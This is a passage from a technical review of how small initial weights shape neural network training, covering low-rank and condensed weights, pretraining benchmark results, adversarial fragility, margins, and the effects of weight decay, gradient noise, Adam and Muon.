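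The other is the attention sink, the tendency of language models to put much of their attention on the first token of a sequence. In the largest models, the average share of attention on that token was about 0.11 higher for p = 2 than for p = 1. Hang and colleagues added a gate to each head that multiplies the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. In models that already used the lower ε, the gates reduced the loss by about 0.047 for p = 2 and 0.004 for p = 1.

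Adding these changes to the original difference gives a gap of roughly 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters. With both fixes, the benefit no longer faded as the models grew, and Hang and colleagues estimate that it equalled making the model about 79% larger. They found the same pattern in two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These had 1.5 and 3 billion total parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

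The 1.5-billion-parameter models with both fixes had the following benchmark scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25.3 | 27.1 |
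| ARC-C | School science questions | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| SocialIQA | Questions about social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |

The scores are low in absolute terms. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%, and the MATH500 gain is 20 more problems out of 500. The differences in loss are better evidence that smaller initialisation helps, because they appear across several model sizes and two architectures.

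### Starting smaller still

Initial weights smaller than those at p = 2 made the loss worse. Hang and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a running vector. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token at the input. If the layers' outputs are too small, the running vector barely changes, so the network initially does little more than copy its input.

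Their calculation compares the lengths of the two parts. After normalisation, a token vector has length √width, and each of the two random matrices in a feed-forward layer multiplies its length by about width^((1−p)/2). The layer's output therefore has length width^(3/2 − p). The embedding has length width^((1−p)/2), so the ratio is

width^(1 − p/2).

Ignoring constant factors, at a width of 2,048 the layers' contribution is about 45 times the embedding for p = 1, equal to it for p = 2, and about 0.02 times it for p = 3. The measured ratios followed this formula.

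The calculation gives the exponent at which the two parts are equal, but it does not prove that equality is best. The evidence for that is that the measured loss was lowest at p = 2. The theory of vanishing initialisation does not predict such an optimum, because in that theory the only drawback of a smaller initialisation is a longer delay. In pretraining, the number of tokens is fixed, and the delay uses up some of them.

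### Stable rank falls and then climbs

Hang and colleagues also tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices during training. With p = 2, it fell steeply at first and then rose. The rows of the matrices first aligned in a few groups, and this alignment weakened as more directions grew. With p = 1, the stable rank started high and declined slowly. Low rank was therefore a temporary phase of training from small weights.

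The same learned change can lower the stable rank for one value of p but not for another. A random 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has a stable rank of about 512, whatever the scale of its entries. If p = 2, its squared singular values sum to 1 and the largest singular value is about 0.04, so adding a rank-one change with singular value 1 lowers the stable rank to about 2. If p = 1, the squared singular values sum to 2,048 and the largest singular value is about 2, so the same change leaves the stable rank near 512. If training then adds 99 more directions of the same strength, the stable rank for p = 2 rises to about 101.

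This also reconciles the results with those of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who found a steady rise. They subtracted the initial weights, which removed the random part from their measurements.

Gradual learning would produce this climb in rank on a task that needs many directions, such as predicting text. Theories of simpler models can lead to a different outcome. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses simplified transformers whose weights first condense and eventually collapse in rank.

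### Does the low-rank phase improve reasoning?

Hang and colleagues argue that small initialisation favours reasoning over memorising. In their account, a network whose complexity grows slowly has to fit the data with as few rules as possible at each stage, so it finds general rules before it memorises individual cases. They support this by comparing individual predictions on 4 billion validation tokens. Most tokens changed little or became slightly harder to predict, while a minority became much easier. The gains were largest for fairly difficult tokens, which often depend on earlier context, and smaller for the very hardest, which are often rare symbols or noise.

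The idea comes from experiments on artificial tasks. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a number x followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation. Symbols 1 to 4 mean add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. For 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, the correct answer was the result of applying both operations. For the pair (3, 4), the training data gave x − 6 instead of x − 10. The pair (4, 3) never appeared in training.

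Transformers with small initial weights answered x − 10 for the unseen pair, as if they had learned each operation separately. Those with larger initial weights answered x − 6, the same answer as for the pair with the symbols reversed. With still larger initial weights, deep models failed even on pairs they had seen. The first layer's query weights had condensed in a few directions in the networks that answered x − 10, but not in those that answered x − 6.

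Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the first answer as reasoning and the second as memorising, but the second also follows a real pattern. Adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, so reversing the symbols does not change the answer for any of the other 14 pairs. The experiment shows that initialisation affects how a network generalises, but the training data alone do not determine a correct answer for the unseen pair.

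Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested language tasks, including PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Models with smaller initial weights did better, but they were also trained with stronger weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of initialisation. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) likewise credits small initialisation together with stronger weight decay, and studies the internal mechanism only in synthetic data and smaller models.

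Yao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation that does not depend on condensation. They trained a small transformer on two tasks at once. In the reasoning task, the answer was the sum of a number and two special tokens. In the memory task, each such combination had its own random answer. With p = 0.6, the network learned both tasks at similar speeds but made no progress on unseen sums. With p = 1.6, it learned the sums, including the unseen ones, much faster than the random answers.

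While the weights are tiny, the gradient for a token's embedding depends only on how often each answer occurs in sequences that contain the token. In the reasoning task, these frequencies differ between tokens. Answers average about 97 in sequences with the special token 11, and about 106 in sequences with the token 20. In the memory task, every special token has the same uniform distribution of answers, so these tokens all receive the same average gradient and the network cannot distinguish them at first.

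To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the memory task so that the range of random answers depended on the tokens. The network still had to memorise the answers, but it learned the task much faster. Their small-weight theory predicts which statistics a network learns first, and reasoning tasks are easier to learn if their tokens differ in those statistics. Yao and colleagues also found that the embeddings became low-rank without condensing, meaning the vectors were linearly dependent but pointed in different directions.

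*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) found that smaller initial weights are not always better. Ali trained two-layer transformers of width 64 to apply two permutations in turn, then tested them on pairs of permutations that had not appeared together in training. The initial weights were the usual p = 1 weights multiplied by a scale α. Without weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs was between 0.13 and 0.17 at every scale. With weight decay, all 12 runs at α = 1.1 reached at least 0.84, but only 8 of 12 runs at α = 0.5 exceeded 0.5.

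At this width, p = 2 corresponds to α = 0.125, so the 12-run comparison does not cover initialisations as small as those in the pretraining study. But Ali also measured how concentrated the singular values of the value matrices were, and accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with this measure. Nor did the first phase of training determine how the network would generalise in this task. Weight decay applied only during a window in the middle of training raised accuracy to 0.93, while the same window at the very start left it at 0.15.

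The largest benchmark gains come from an earlier pretraining study that changed several things at once. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) raised GSM8K scores from 21.8 to 40.2 in a model with 0.9 billion parameters and from 52.8 to 63.8 in one with 2.4 billion. Both comparisons also increased weight decay tenfold. In the larger model, they used p = 1.16 instead of p = 2 because of spikes in the loss. At a width of 2,048, this gives the starting weights a standard deviation of 0.012, slightly more than half the usual 0.022. Weight decay may therefore account for much of the gain.

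The 2026 study separates the effects of initialisation and weight decay more clearly, but its benchmark results do not show a neat split between reasoning and memory. Scores rose by 4.2 points on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts, and by 1.3 points on the reasoning tasks in BBH. A general improvement in prediction could explain both gains.

Besides affecting the rank, smaller initial weights alter the balance between the layers and the embedding and make each training step larger relative to the weights. The 1.5-billion-parameter models had a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which is about 1% of a typical starting weight for p = 1 and 41% for p = 2. With Adam, a weight can move by roughly the learning rate in one step, so some of the benefit might come from the weights changing faster relative to their size.

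Xu and colleagues describe a strong correlation between condensation and reasoning, but the evidence does not yet show that one causes the other. Testing this would require changing the low-rank phase separately from the size of the weights. One way would be to start a language model from large weights that are already close to low rank, as Zhang, Saxe and Latham did with linear networks, and compare its reasoning with that of a model started from small random weights.

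## What the learned functions look like

It is hard to isolate how low rank affects a language model's predictions, but for small ReLU networks we can write down the learned function and see how low-rank or condensed weights affect it. These weights help prediction when the target function is about as simple as they are, and can harm it otherwise.

### Few directions and few kinks

If the first layer of a network has rank k, the network's output depends on only k weighted sums of the inputs, r₁·x, …, r_k·x, where r₁, …, r_k are the layer's singular directions in the input space. Moving the input perpendicular to all k directions leaves the output unchanged. If the other singular values are at most some small ε instead of zero, moving the input a distance δ in such a perpendicular direction changes the first layer's weighted sums by at most εδ.

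Condensation restricts the function further. A ReLU neuron's output is linear on either side of a crease, where its weighted sum is zero. Neurons with weight vectors pointing the same way share a crease, so a two-layer network whose neurons form k such groups has at most k creases, however wide it is. With a single input x and a bias, the crease of ReLU(wx + b) is a kink at x = −b/w, so k groups produce a curve with at most k kinks.

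Low rank alone does not limit the number of kinks in this way, because neurons that receive the same weighted sum can still have different biases. Condensation does limit their number, which is why the neurons had to spread out in Xu and colleagues' experiment with four ReLU functions. The target has kinks at −0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and a single group of neurons can reproduce only one of them.

### One dataset, two starts

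Suppose the training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have label 1, and (0, 0, 1) has label −1. These inputs are perpendicular, so the theorem of Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion applies. From vanishing initialisation, a wide enough two-layer ReLU network without biases learns

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃).

This function has two creases and depends on two combinations of the three inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₃.

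For a large start, consider the lazy limit of a very wide network whose output is initially zero and whose layers have equal variance. Its neural tangent kernel for two inputs at angle θ is proportional to

|x||x′|(sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ).

The learned function combines the three kernels, one centred on each training input, to fit the labels. Each neuron's direction barely changes during training, so 1,000 neurons give the function about 1,000 different creases.

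Both networks fit the training data, but they disagree elsewhere. All four inputs below have x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0:

| Input | Small start | Large start | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 1 | 1.44 | 2 |
| (3, −2, 0) | 1 | 1.96 | 3 |

If the true function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃), the network with small initial weights recovers it exactly from three examples. The function in the last column depends on three directions but fits the same examples, so they don't determine which network is right. If the function in the last column is the true one, the network with large initial weights is closer to it on the last two inputs.

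*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) reports a matching contrast in weight size for networks trained on 32 perpendicular inputs with random labels. When the neurons started with length 10⁻³⁰/√width, the final sum of squared weights approached its theoretical minimum as width increased. With He initialisation, the sum kept increasing with width.

### Too few directions to fit the data

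Early alignment can leave a network unable to fit its training data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for sets of three points arranged roughly in a V. One set that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. A constant second input of 1 serves as the bias.

While the weights are tiny, the label-weighted average of the inputs is (0, 0.7). Every neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and is active on at least one point turns towards (0, 1), where it is active on all three points. Neurons with negative outgoing weights shrink, and neurons that are inactive on every point never move. The neurons that turned then act like a linear network and converge to the least-squares line. This line is the constant 0.7, which is 0.3 too low at the two outer points and 0.6 too high in the middle.

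Two neurons would be enough for a perfect fit:

f(x) = ReLU(0.1 − x) + 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.1).

Their weight vectors point in opposite directions, so even a rank-one first layer could fit these data. Training does not reach such a fit because the surviving neurons all point the same way. A neuron active only on the right-hand point could lower the loss by raising the output there, but no such neuron remains after alignment. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight would not help either, because to lower the output in the middle it must also be active on at least one outer point, where it would raise the loss at least as much as it lowers it in the middle.

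The result holds at any width if α is below a threshold that depends only on the data. It also requires each neuron's outgoing weight to start at least as large as its incoming weight vector. Without that condition, some outgoing weights change sign during alignment, more directions survive, and the network fits these three points. In another experiment without it, however, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons on data that needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate initialisation scale may be the best compromise in practice, since lazy training from large weights fits the data perfectly but may predict worse.

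### When an imperfect fit predicts better

Failing to fit every label can be an advantage when the labels are noisy. In later work, Boursier and Flammarion (2024, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*) study labels of the form β·x plus noise, so the target depends on a single direction, β.

With few examples, noise affects the label-weighted averages that guide early alignment, so neurons can settle in many directions. With many examples, the noise averages out, and under the analysis's assumptions only two directions remain, close to β and −β when the inputs are nearly white. The network then converges to one ReLU function fitted by least squares to the examples with positive β·x, minus another fitted to the rest. The resulting function is almost linear and does not fit most of the noise.

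The theorem requires the number of examples n to be at least of order d³ log d, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that is about 4.6 million examples for 100 inputs. It also assumes that β·x stays away from zero, which ordinary Gaussian inputs do not satisfy.

Their experiments dropped this last assumption. They trained 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs with d = 5, starting from weights of variance 10⁻⁵/width:

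| | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits every training label | Yes | No |
| Neurons within about 26° of the least-squares direction or its opposite | 31% | 91% |
| Test loss | Much higher than least squares | Slightly higher than least squares, close to the noise level |

The change came at about 3,000 examples. The network has 60,000 weights, so it had ample capacity to fit 5,000 noisy labels.

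The improvement here depends on the network having missed mostly noise, whereas in the V-shaped example it missed part of the pattern. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture, but have not proved, that with enough examples the number of early directions stays small whenever a small network generates the labels.

Early alignment may not fully explain why the networks fail to fit all the labels. The researchers also found this failure in networks with GELU activations, although the loss of directions in the theory is specific to ReLU and leaky ReLU. Other researchers attribute such failures to large training steps, which make perfect fits unstable. But very small steps did not restore a perfect fit in the ReLU experiments, so step size cannot be the only cause.

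### Small changes that flip a classification

A classifier can predict well on new data and still give the wrong answer after a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient flow produces such classifiers even when much more robust ones exist. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

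The problem appears in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1) and divided by d. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the output at each centre equals its label. But the weight vector has length √(k/d), so moving a centre a distance √(d/k) parallel to this vector can bring the output to zero. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the centres have length 100, and a change of length 10 is enough.

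Frei and colleagues also construct a ReLU network with one neuron per cluster, each with a negative bias that keeps it inactive on the other clusters. In the same example, changing this network's answer at a cluster centre requires moving the input by about 71, half the distance between two centres. A smaller move changes the linear classifier's answer because it can shift the input slightly along all 100 centres at once, and these small effects add up.

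Trained two-layer ReLU networks also have this weakness. If each label covers a constant fraction of the clusters, perturbing the input by a distance of order √(d/k) flips the prediction on almost every new example. The same direction works for every input, with its sign depending on the label, and for every network that training might reach.

This result holds at any initialisation scale, provided that gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss brings the training loss below 1/n and training continues for long enough. Once the loss is below 1/n, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for margin maximisation, and the proof shows that every such point is fragile.

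Early alignment can produce the same kind of averaging sooner. On perpendicular inputs, the neurons that come to dominate point along sums of examples that share a label, as in the three-example network above. Li, Pan and colleagues (*Feature Averaging*, 2024) prove that gradient descent can make each neuron an average of cluster centres, and report related behaviour on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also find that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. Min and Vidal (*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, 2024) replace ReLU with a polynomial version and prove that gradient flow then finds a robust classifier on clustered data.

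Smaller initial weights help against another kind of change to the input. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The gradient for each first-layer neuron is a combination of those inputs, so the part of the neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. If the initial weights are large, this random part makes the output sensitive to directions absent from the data. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), cite a result by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that initialising at a smaller scale makes networks more robust to changes perpendicular to the subspace. Low rank removes the network's dependence on unused directions, but it doesn't protect against changes along the directions it does use.

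### Low-rank classifiers can have smaller margins

A classifier with many classes computes a score for each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Its margin is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the correct class's score and any other class's score. To compare classifiers fairly, we can first scale each classifier's table of scores so that its squared entries sum to 1.

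With K equally common classes, the margin is largest when the classes' score vectors are as far apart in angle as possible. This arrangement, known as neural collapse, has rank K − 1. *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows why deep networks may learn a lower-rank arrangement instead. It studies linear networks with perpendicular inputs, trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

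For ten classes with one example each, neural collapse has a scaled margin of 0.33. An alternative of rank 5, which groups the classes into opposite pairs, has a scaled margin of only 0.22. But a product of matrices retains more of its size when each matrix has fewer equally strong directions. If each layer's squared weights sum to 1, the actual gaps between scores are:

| Number of layers | Neural collapse, rank 9 | Opposite pairs, rank 5 |
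|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

In networks with three or more layers, the low-rank solution achieves a larger gap with the same total weight, although its scaled margin is smaller. It reduces the training loss by making the network more confident, but separates the classes less. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, had found the same bias towards low-rank solutions in networks with weight decay. The 2026 study shows that depth can produce this bias without any regularisation penalty.

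Initialisation affects which solution training reaches, because depth widens the gaps between singular values while the scores are near zero, and a smaller start leaves more time for this to happen. With four layers, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its 3/2 power. If two of them start at 0.001 and 0.0005, the second is at 0.005 when the first reaches 1, compared with 0.19 if they start at 0.1 and 0.05.

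Garrod and colleagues tested the effect of initialisation scale in four-layer networks with 16 classes, averaging over ten runs at each scale. Smaller initial weights led to score matrices of lower effective rank. These runs used an initialisation that fixes the singular directions in advance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same relation holds for ordinary random weights.

Width can also work against low rank. In very wide networks with small random weights, the initial gradient pushes the scores towards neural collapse, and all K − 1 directions grow at nearly the same rate, so this is another case where the data provide no gap. Narrower networks start with larger random differences, which depth can amplify.

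Garrod and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with extra fully connected ReLU layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding more of these layers lowered the effective rank of the scores, while greater width generally raised it. Across 45 MNIST models, those with lower rank tended to make worse predictions on new images. These models varied in depth and width, so the comparison does not show that smaller initial weights caused the worse predictions.

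### Correct predictions before the loss falls

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so dividing all the scores by a million doesn't change its prediction. But the loss barely changes while the scores are tiny. A network can therefore learn to classify correctly early in training, while the loss is still nearly flat.

*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) shows that this happens, and that the network can then lose most of its accuracy before the loss falls. For two-layer linear networks with white inputs, the paper averages the output matrix over random initialisations. In suitable units of time, the averaged matrix's component along the k-th singular direction of the target is proportional to sinh(2s_k t), where s_k is the target's k-th singular value.

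At first, sinh(2s_k t) is approximately 2s_k t, so the average output is a tiny copy of the whole target. In a wide network, this copy soon outweighs the random initial output, and the network makes the same predictions as the fully trained one. Later, the largest singular value dominates, and if it is unique, the scores become nearly rank-one. The network can then predict only about two classes, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most about 20%, and recovers when the weaker directions grow.

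Random differences between neurons can cause a similar fall. Suppose a network must assign symbols to classes, with four symbols in one class and one in another. The two singular values are 2 and 1, the square roots of the class sizes. For the lone symbol, the correct class's score grows like e^(2t). The larger class's score on that symbol is random and starts smaller, but grows like e^(3t). With 100 hidden neurons, the random score is typically about e^t/10 times the correct one, so it reaches the same size at t ≈ 2.3 and, if positive, may then exceed it. If the initial weights have standard deviation 10⁻⁶, every score is still below a millionth at that point.

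Gusev and colleagues prove that, for large random assignments of this kind, accuracy approaches 100% and then falls towards zero, both while the outputs and the change in loss are still vanishingly small. Accuracy later returns to 100% and stays there if the number of hidden neurons exceeds about 63% of the number of symbols. If every symbol has its own class, all the singular values are equal, and the accuracy of a two-layer linear network never falls.

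The proofs cover only linear networks with squared error, but the same rise and fall appeared in ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, on both training and test images. Smaller initial weights made the stages more distinct. Accuracy was usually lowest around the time the loss began to drop. At that point in an MNIST network with one hidden layer, fewer neurons contributed to the scores, and the network predicted fewer of the ten digits.

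## Other causes of low rank, and how to tell them apart

A network can start from large random weights and still end with low-rank ones. Weight decay, gradient noise and weight normalisation can all lower the rank during training, and the optimiser can strengthen or cancel the effect of small initialisation. Low rank in a trained network therefore does not prove that small initialisation caused it.

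### Weight decay and the rank of a gradient

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Take a layer with weight matrix W, and let h be the input it receives on one training example. W affects the loss on that example only through the product Wh. By the chain rule, the example's gradient is therefore ghᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to Wh, and this matrix has rank at most one. At a stationary point, the N examples' gradients and the penalty cancel:

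W = −(1/(2λN)) Σ g_i h_iᵀ.

The penalty limits the rank of W to at most N. Without it, the condition requires only that the gradients sum to zero, which does not limit the rank.

For a large training set, a limit of N means little. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derive a limit that does not depend on N. With step size η and batches of B examples, each training step is

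W_(t+1) = (1 − 2ηλ)W_t − η × (average gradient over the batch).

After n steps, W equals (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ times its earlier value, plus a combination of nB matrices of rank at most one. The earlier value includes whatever remains of the initial weights, and its share shrinks exponentially. Once the size of W has settled, W is therefore within a fraction δ of its own size from a matrix of rank at most

B ln(2/δ)/(2ηλ).

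For a convolutional layer, this number is multiplied by the number of image patches the layer reads. The result holds for any data and any initialisation scale, but the bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network of width 10,000 with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, for which the bound is about 7,100 at δ = 0.3. With B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, it would be about 2.4 million.

Their experiments support the trends the formula predicts. In image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, average rank fell with smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size and step size made little difference. This fits the derivation, because the initial weights' share never shrinks without weight decay.

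Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a much lower rank under a stronger assumption. They study two-layer ReLU networks with one output and assume that the gradient, including the penalty, is zero on every batch of a fixed size. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the average gradient unchanged, so all the examples have the same gradient. The first layer is a multiple of this gradient and has rank one.

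However, the assumption is very restrictive. Every row of an example's first-layer gradient is a multiple of that example's input, so if two inputs point in different directions, only a zero matrix can satisfy the assumption for both. Chen and colleagues also give an approximate version, in which the batch gradients have size at most ε and W lies within Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. This guarantee is weak if the data contain two perpendicular inputs, because by the same argument Bε/λ is then at least 71% of the size of W. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since low rank appeared only with weight decay in their regression and classification tests.

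Weight normalisation acts in a similar way. The network stores a layer's weights as a matrix V of fixed size and learns the overall scale separately. Training updates V using only the part of the gradient that would not change its size. When that part is zero, the batch gradient is a multiple of V, so V has the same low rank as the gradient unless the gradient is itself zero. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Mengjia Xu and co-workers, who combine normalisation with a form of weight decay and obtain rank at most 2 in every layer, again assuming zero gradient on every batch. Normalisation alone does not guarantee low rank, because when the network fits the data perfectly, every example's gradient is zero and V can have any rank.

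When low rank appears during training can help identify its cause. With small initial weights, neurons align before the loss falls. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in a ReLU network with 200 neurons, large initial weights and weight decay. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in many directions, and they had formed tight groups by epoch 80,000. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, and the small remaining errors keep changing the neurons' directions.

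### Gradient noise

Mini-batches also make the gradient noisy, and noise alone can align weights. Varre and colleagues show this in a two-layer linear network with one output, where noise alone drives the updates. Let w_i be the vector of weights from input i to the hidden neurons, and let a be the vector of outgoing weights. A random vector of errors ξ changes w_i by ξ_i a, and changes a by Σ ξ_i w_i. Each step therefore multiplies the matrix whose rows are w₁, …, w_d and a by a random matrix. A product of many random matrices usually stretches one direction far more than the others, which makes the rows nearly parallel. Varre and colleagues prove that the average misalignment between each w_i and a tends to zero from any starting scale, even though the weights grow without limit.

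In real training, the loss keeps the weights from growing like this. Varre and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent with gradient descent that adds fresh noise to the labels at every step, on a regression task with five inputs. Ordinary gradient descent left the weaker singular values of the first layer unchanged, but label noise shrank them, so the layer approached low rank even from a larger initialisation. Mini-batch noise without weight decay has a more limited effect, because it disappears once the network fits every example exactly.

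Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, combine noise with weight decay in linear networks that have at least three layers. To produce a matrix with singular values σ_i, L layers need a sum of squared weights of at least

L Σ σ_i^(2/L).

For two layers, this penalty is twice the nuclear norm, so singular values of (2, 0) and (1, 1) both give a penalty of 4. For four layers, they give 5.7 and 8. The four-layer penalty favours low rank more strongly, but it also creates local minima of different ranks, and full-batch gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high.

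Stochastic gradient descent can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank, but not back. A three-layer example explains the difference. If a singular direction has strength a in every layer, and the errors push it up with strength g, then

da/dt = ga² − 2λa.

When a is below 2λ/g, weight decay shrinks the direction to zero. A deep network with weight decay therefore never grows away from zero if all its weights start below this threshold. With two layers, the equation is instead da/dt = (g − 2λ)a, so a direction with g above 2λ can regrow from any nonzero size.

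For matrix completion, Wang and Jacot prove that stochastic gradient descent eventually gets close to the set of matrices of rank r or less, for any r ≥ 1, and never leaves. Long enough training therefore brings the matrix close to rank 1 or 0, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. Their proof relies on a rare event in which the algorithm samples from only r columns for about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength, while weight decay removes the other columns.

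In one experiment, Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network on the entries 1, 0.25 and 1 of a 2 × 2 matrix, which has rank one if the missing entry is 4. With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Reducing η and λ after the jump gave the correct missing entry, but reducing them before it gave a rank-two solution. Two of the three observed entries share a column, so the chance of drawing only from that column 50 times in a row is (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. This jump therefore almost certainly happened in some other way. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that their predicted waiting times can be absurdly long, and that their proof assumes sampling with replacement, whereas practical training usually goes through the whole dataset once per epoch.

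### Adam and Muon

Rotating a linear network's hidden neurons before training changes the matrix that Adam learns, but not the one that gradient descent learns. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, so its steps depend on the coordinate axes. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). In axes turned by 45°, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

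The division also gives weak directions relatively large steps, and so reduces the differences in growth rate that produce low rank. Singh separated this effect from the dependence on axes, using the task of recovering a rank-3 matrix without weight decay:

| Optimiser | Effective rank | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 14.5 | 0.57 |
| Adam with one shared scale per matrix row | 9.0 | 0.46 |
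| Adam with one shared scale for all weights | 5.4 | 0.20 |

Sharing a scale along each row removes the dependence on rotations of the hidden neurons, but rows can still have different step sizes. This closes about 30% of the gap in error, so most of the gap comes from the unequal scaling itself.

Singh found the same ordering in a small transformer trained on modular addition from standard initialisation. The change in the product of the query and key matrices had an average effective rank of 12.3 with stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 with the single-scale version of Adam and 17.1 with Adam.

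Rotating the gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way, but Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to approximately 1. In an aligned two-layer network, a direction's strength in each layer therefore grows at a constant rate, da/dt = 1, whatever its target singular value s. If both layers start near zero, their product in that direction is t², which reaches s at t = √s. For the earlier matrix with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, the weaker direction reaches its target at t = 1.5 and the stronger at t = 2.6. The two directions are the same size until t = 1.5, and starting closer to zero does not separate them.

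Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, present this result for a simplified version of Muon without momentum, and show that this optimiser can harm generalisation. They trained a linear network with seven input formats, seven output formats and a shared 64 × 64 hidden layer to perform one four-item task. Training covered only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layer reached a rank of about 4, and the network also solved the other 35 combinations. Simplified Muon fitted the training data equally well, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and the network failed on most unseen combinations.

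Equal growth does not always lead to high rank, though. In Singh's experiments, Muon recovered matrices of exactly rank 3 better than gradient descent. But gradient descent did better when more than about 4% of the target's sum of squares lay outside the target's three strongest directions. Muon fits such weak directions as early as the strong ones.

### Low-rank changes at ordinary scales

At ordinary initialisation scales, the random starting weights can hide a low-rank change made by training. In *InRank*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the starting weights and study the difference, W_t − W₀. For two-layer linear networks with perpendicular inputs and aligned starting weights, they extend the exact solution of Saxe and colleagues to this difference. If a direction's strength in the product of the layers starts at u₀ and has target s, its change over time is the S-shaped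 curve from u₀ towards s, minus u₀.

The formula holds for any u₀, but the stages are distinct only if u₀ is much smaller than s. Suppose two directions have targets 2 and 1. When the stronger direction has made half of its total change, the weaker has made 1.4% of its own if u₀ = 0.0001, and 38% if u₀ = 0.5. A large u₀ can also produce a high-rank change, because every direction with a target of zero has to shrink by u₀.

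Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and found that the singular values of the change in the weights grew one after another under three standard initialisation methods. They also built a training algorithm that stores this change as a low-rank matrix and raises its rank when necessary. On GPT-2 models, it matched ordinary training with at most 33% of the full rank, which would still allow about 250 directions for a matrix of rank 768. Because the algorithm imposes the limit on rank, its success shows that a change of this rank is sufficient, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

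Xu and colleagues prove that, for a network with K outputs, most of the first layer's change lies in a 2K-dimensional subspace. They also explain why the change can be low-rank. The first layer's gradient depends on the K output errors and on the slope of the activation at each neuron. When the activation is smooth and the weights are small, every slope is close to the same constant, so the gradient has rank at most about K. ReLU slopes are 0 or 1 however small the weights are, and in the experiments the weights moved noticeably more outside the subspace in ReLU networks than in networks with smooth activations.

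This theorem applies only when the initial singular values are below a threshold set by the data and the second layer. The experiments also show the same concentration in deeper networks trained with momentum, Adam or Muon. Having few outputs can therefore keep the weight change low-rank even with optimisers that weaken the preference for strong directions.

### Does training forget its starting scale?

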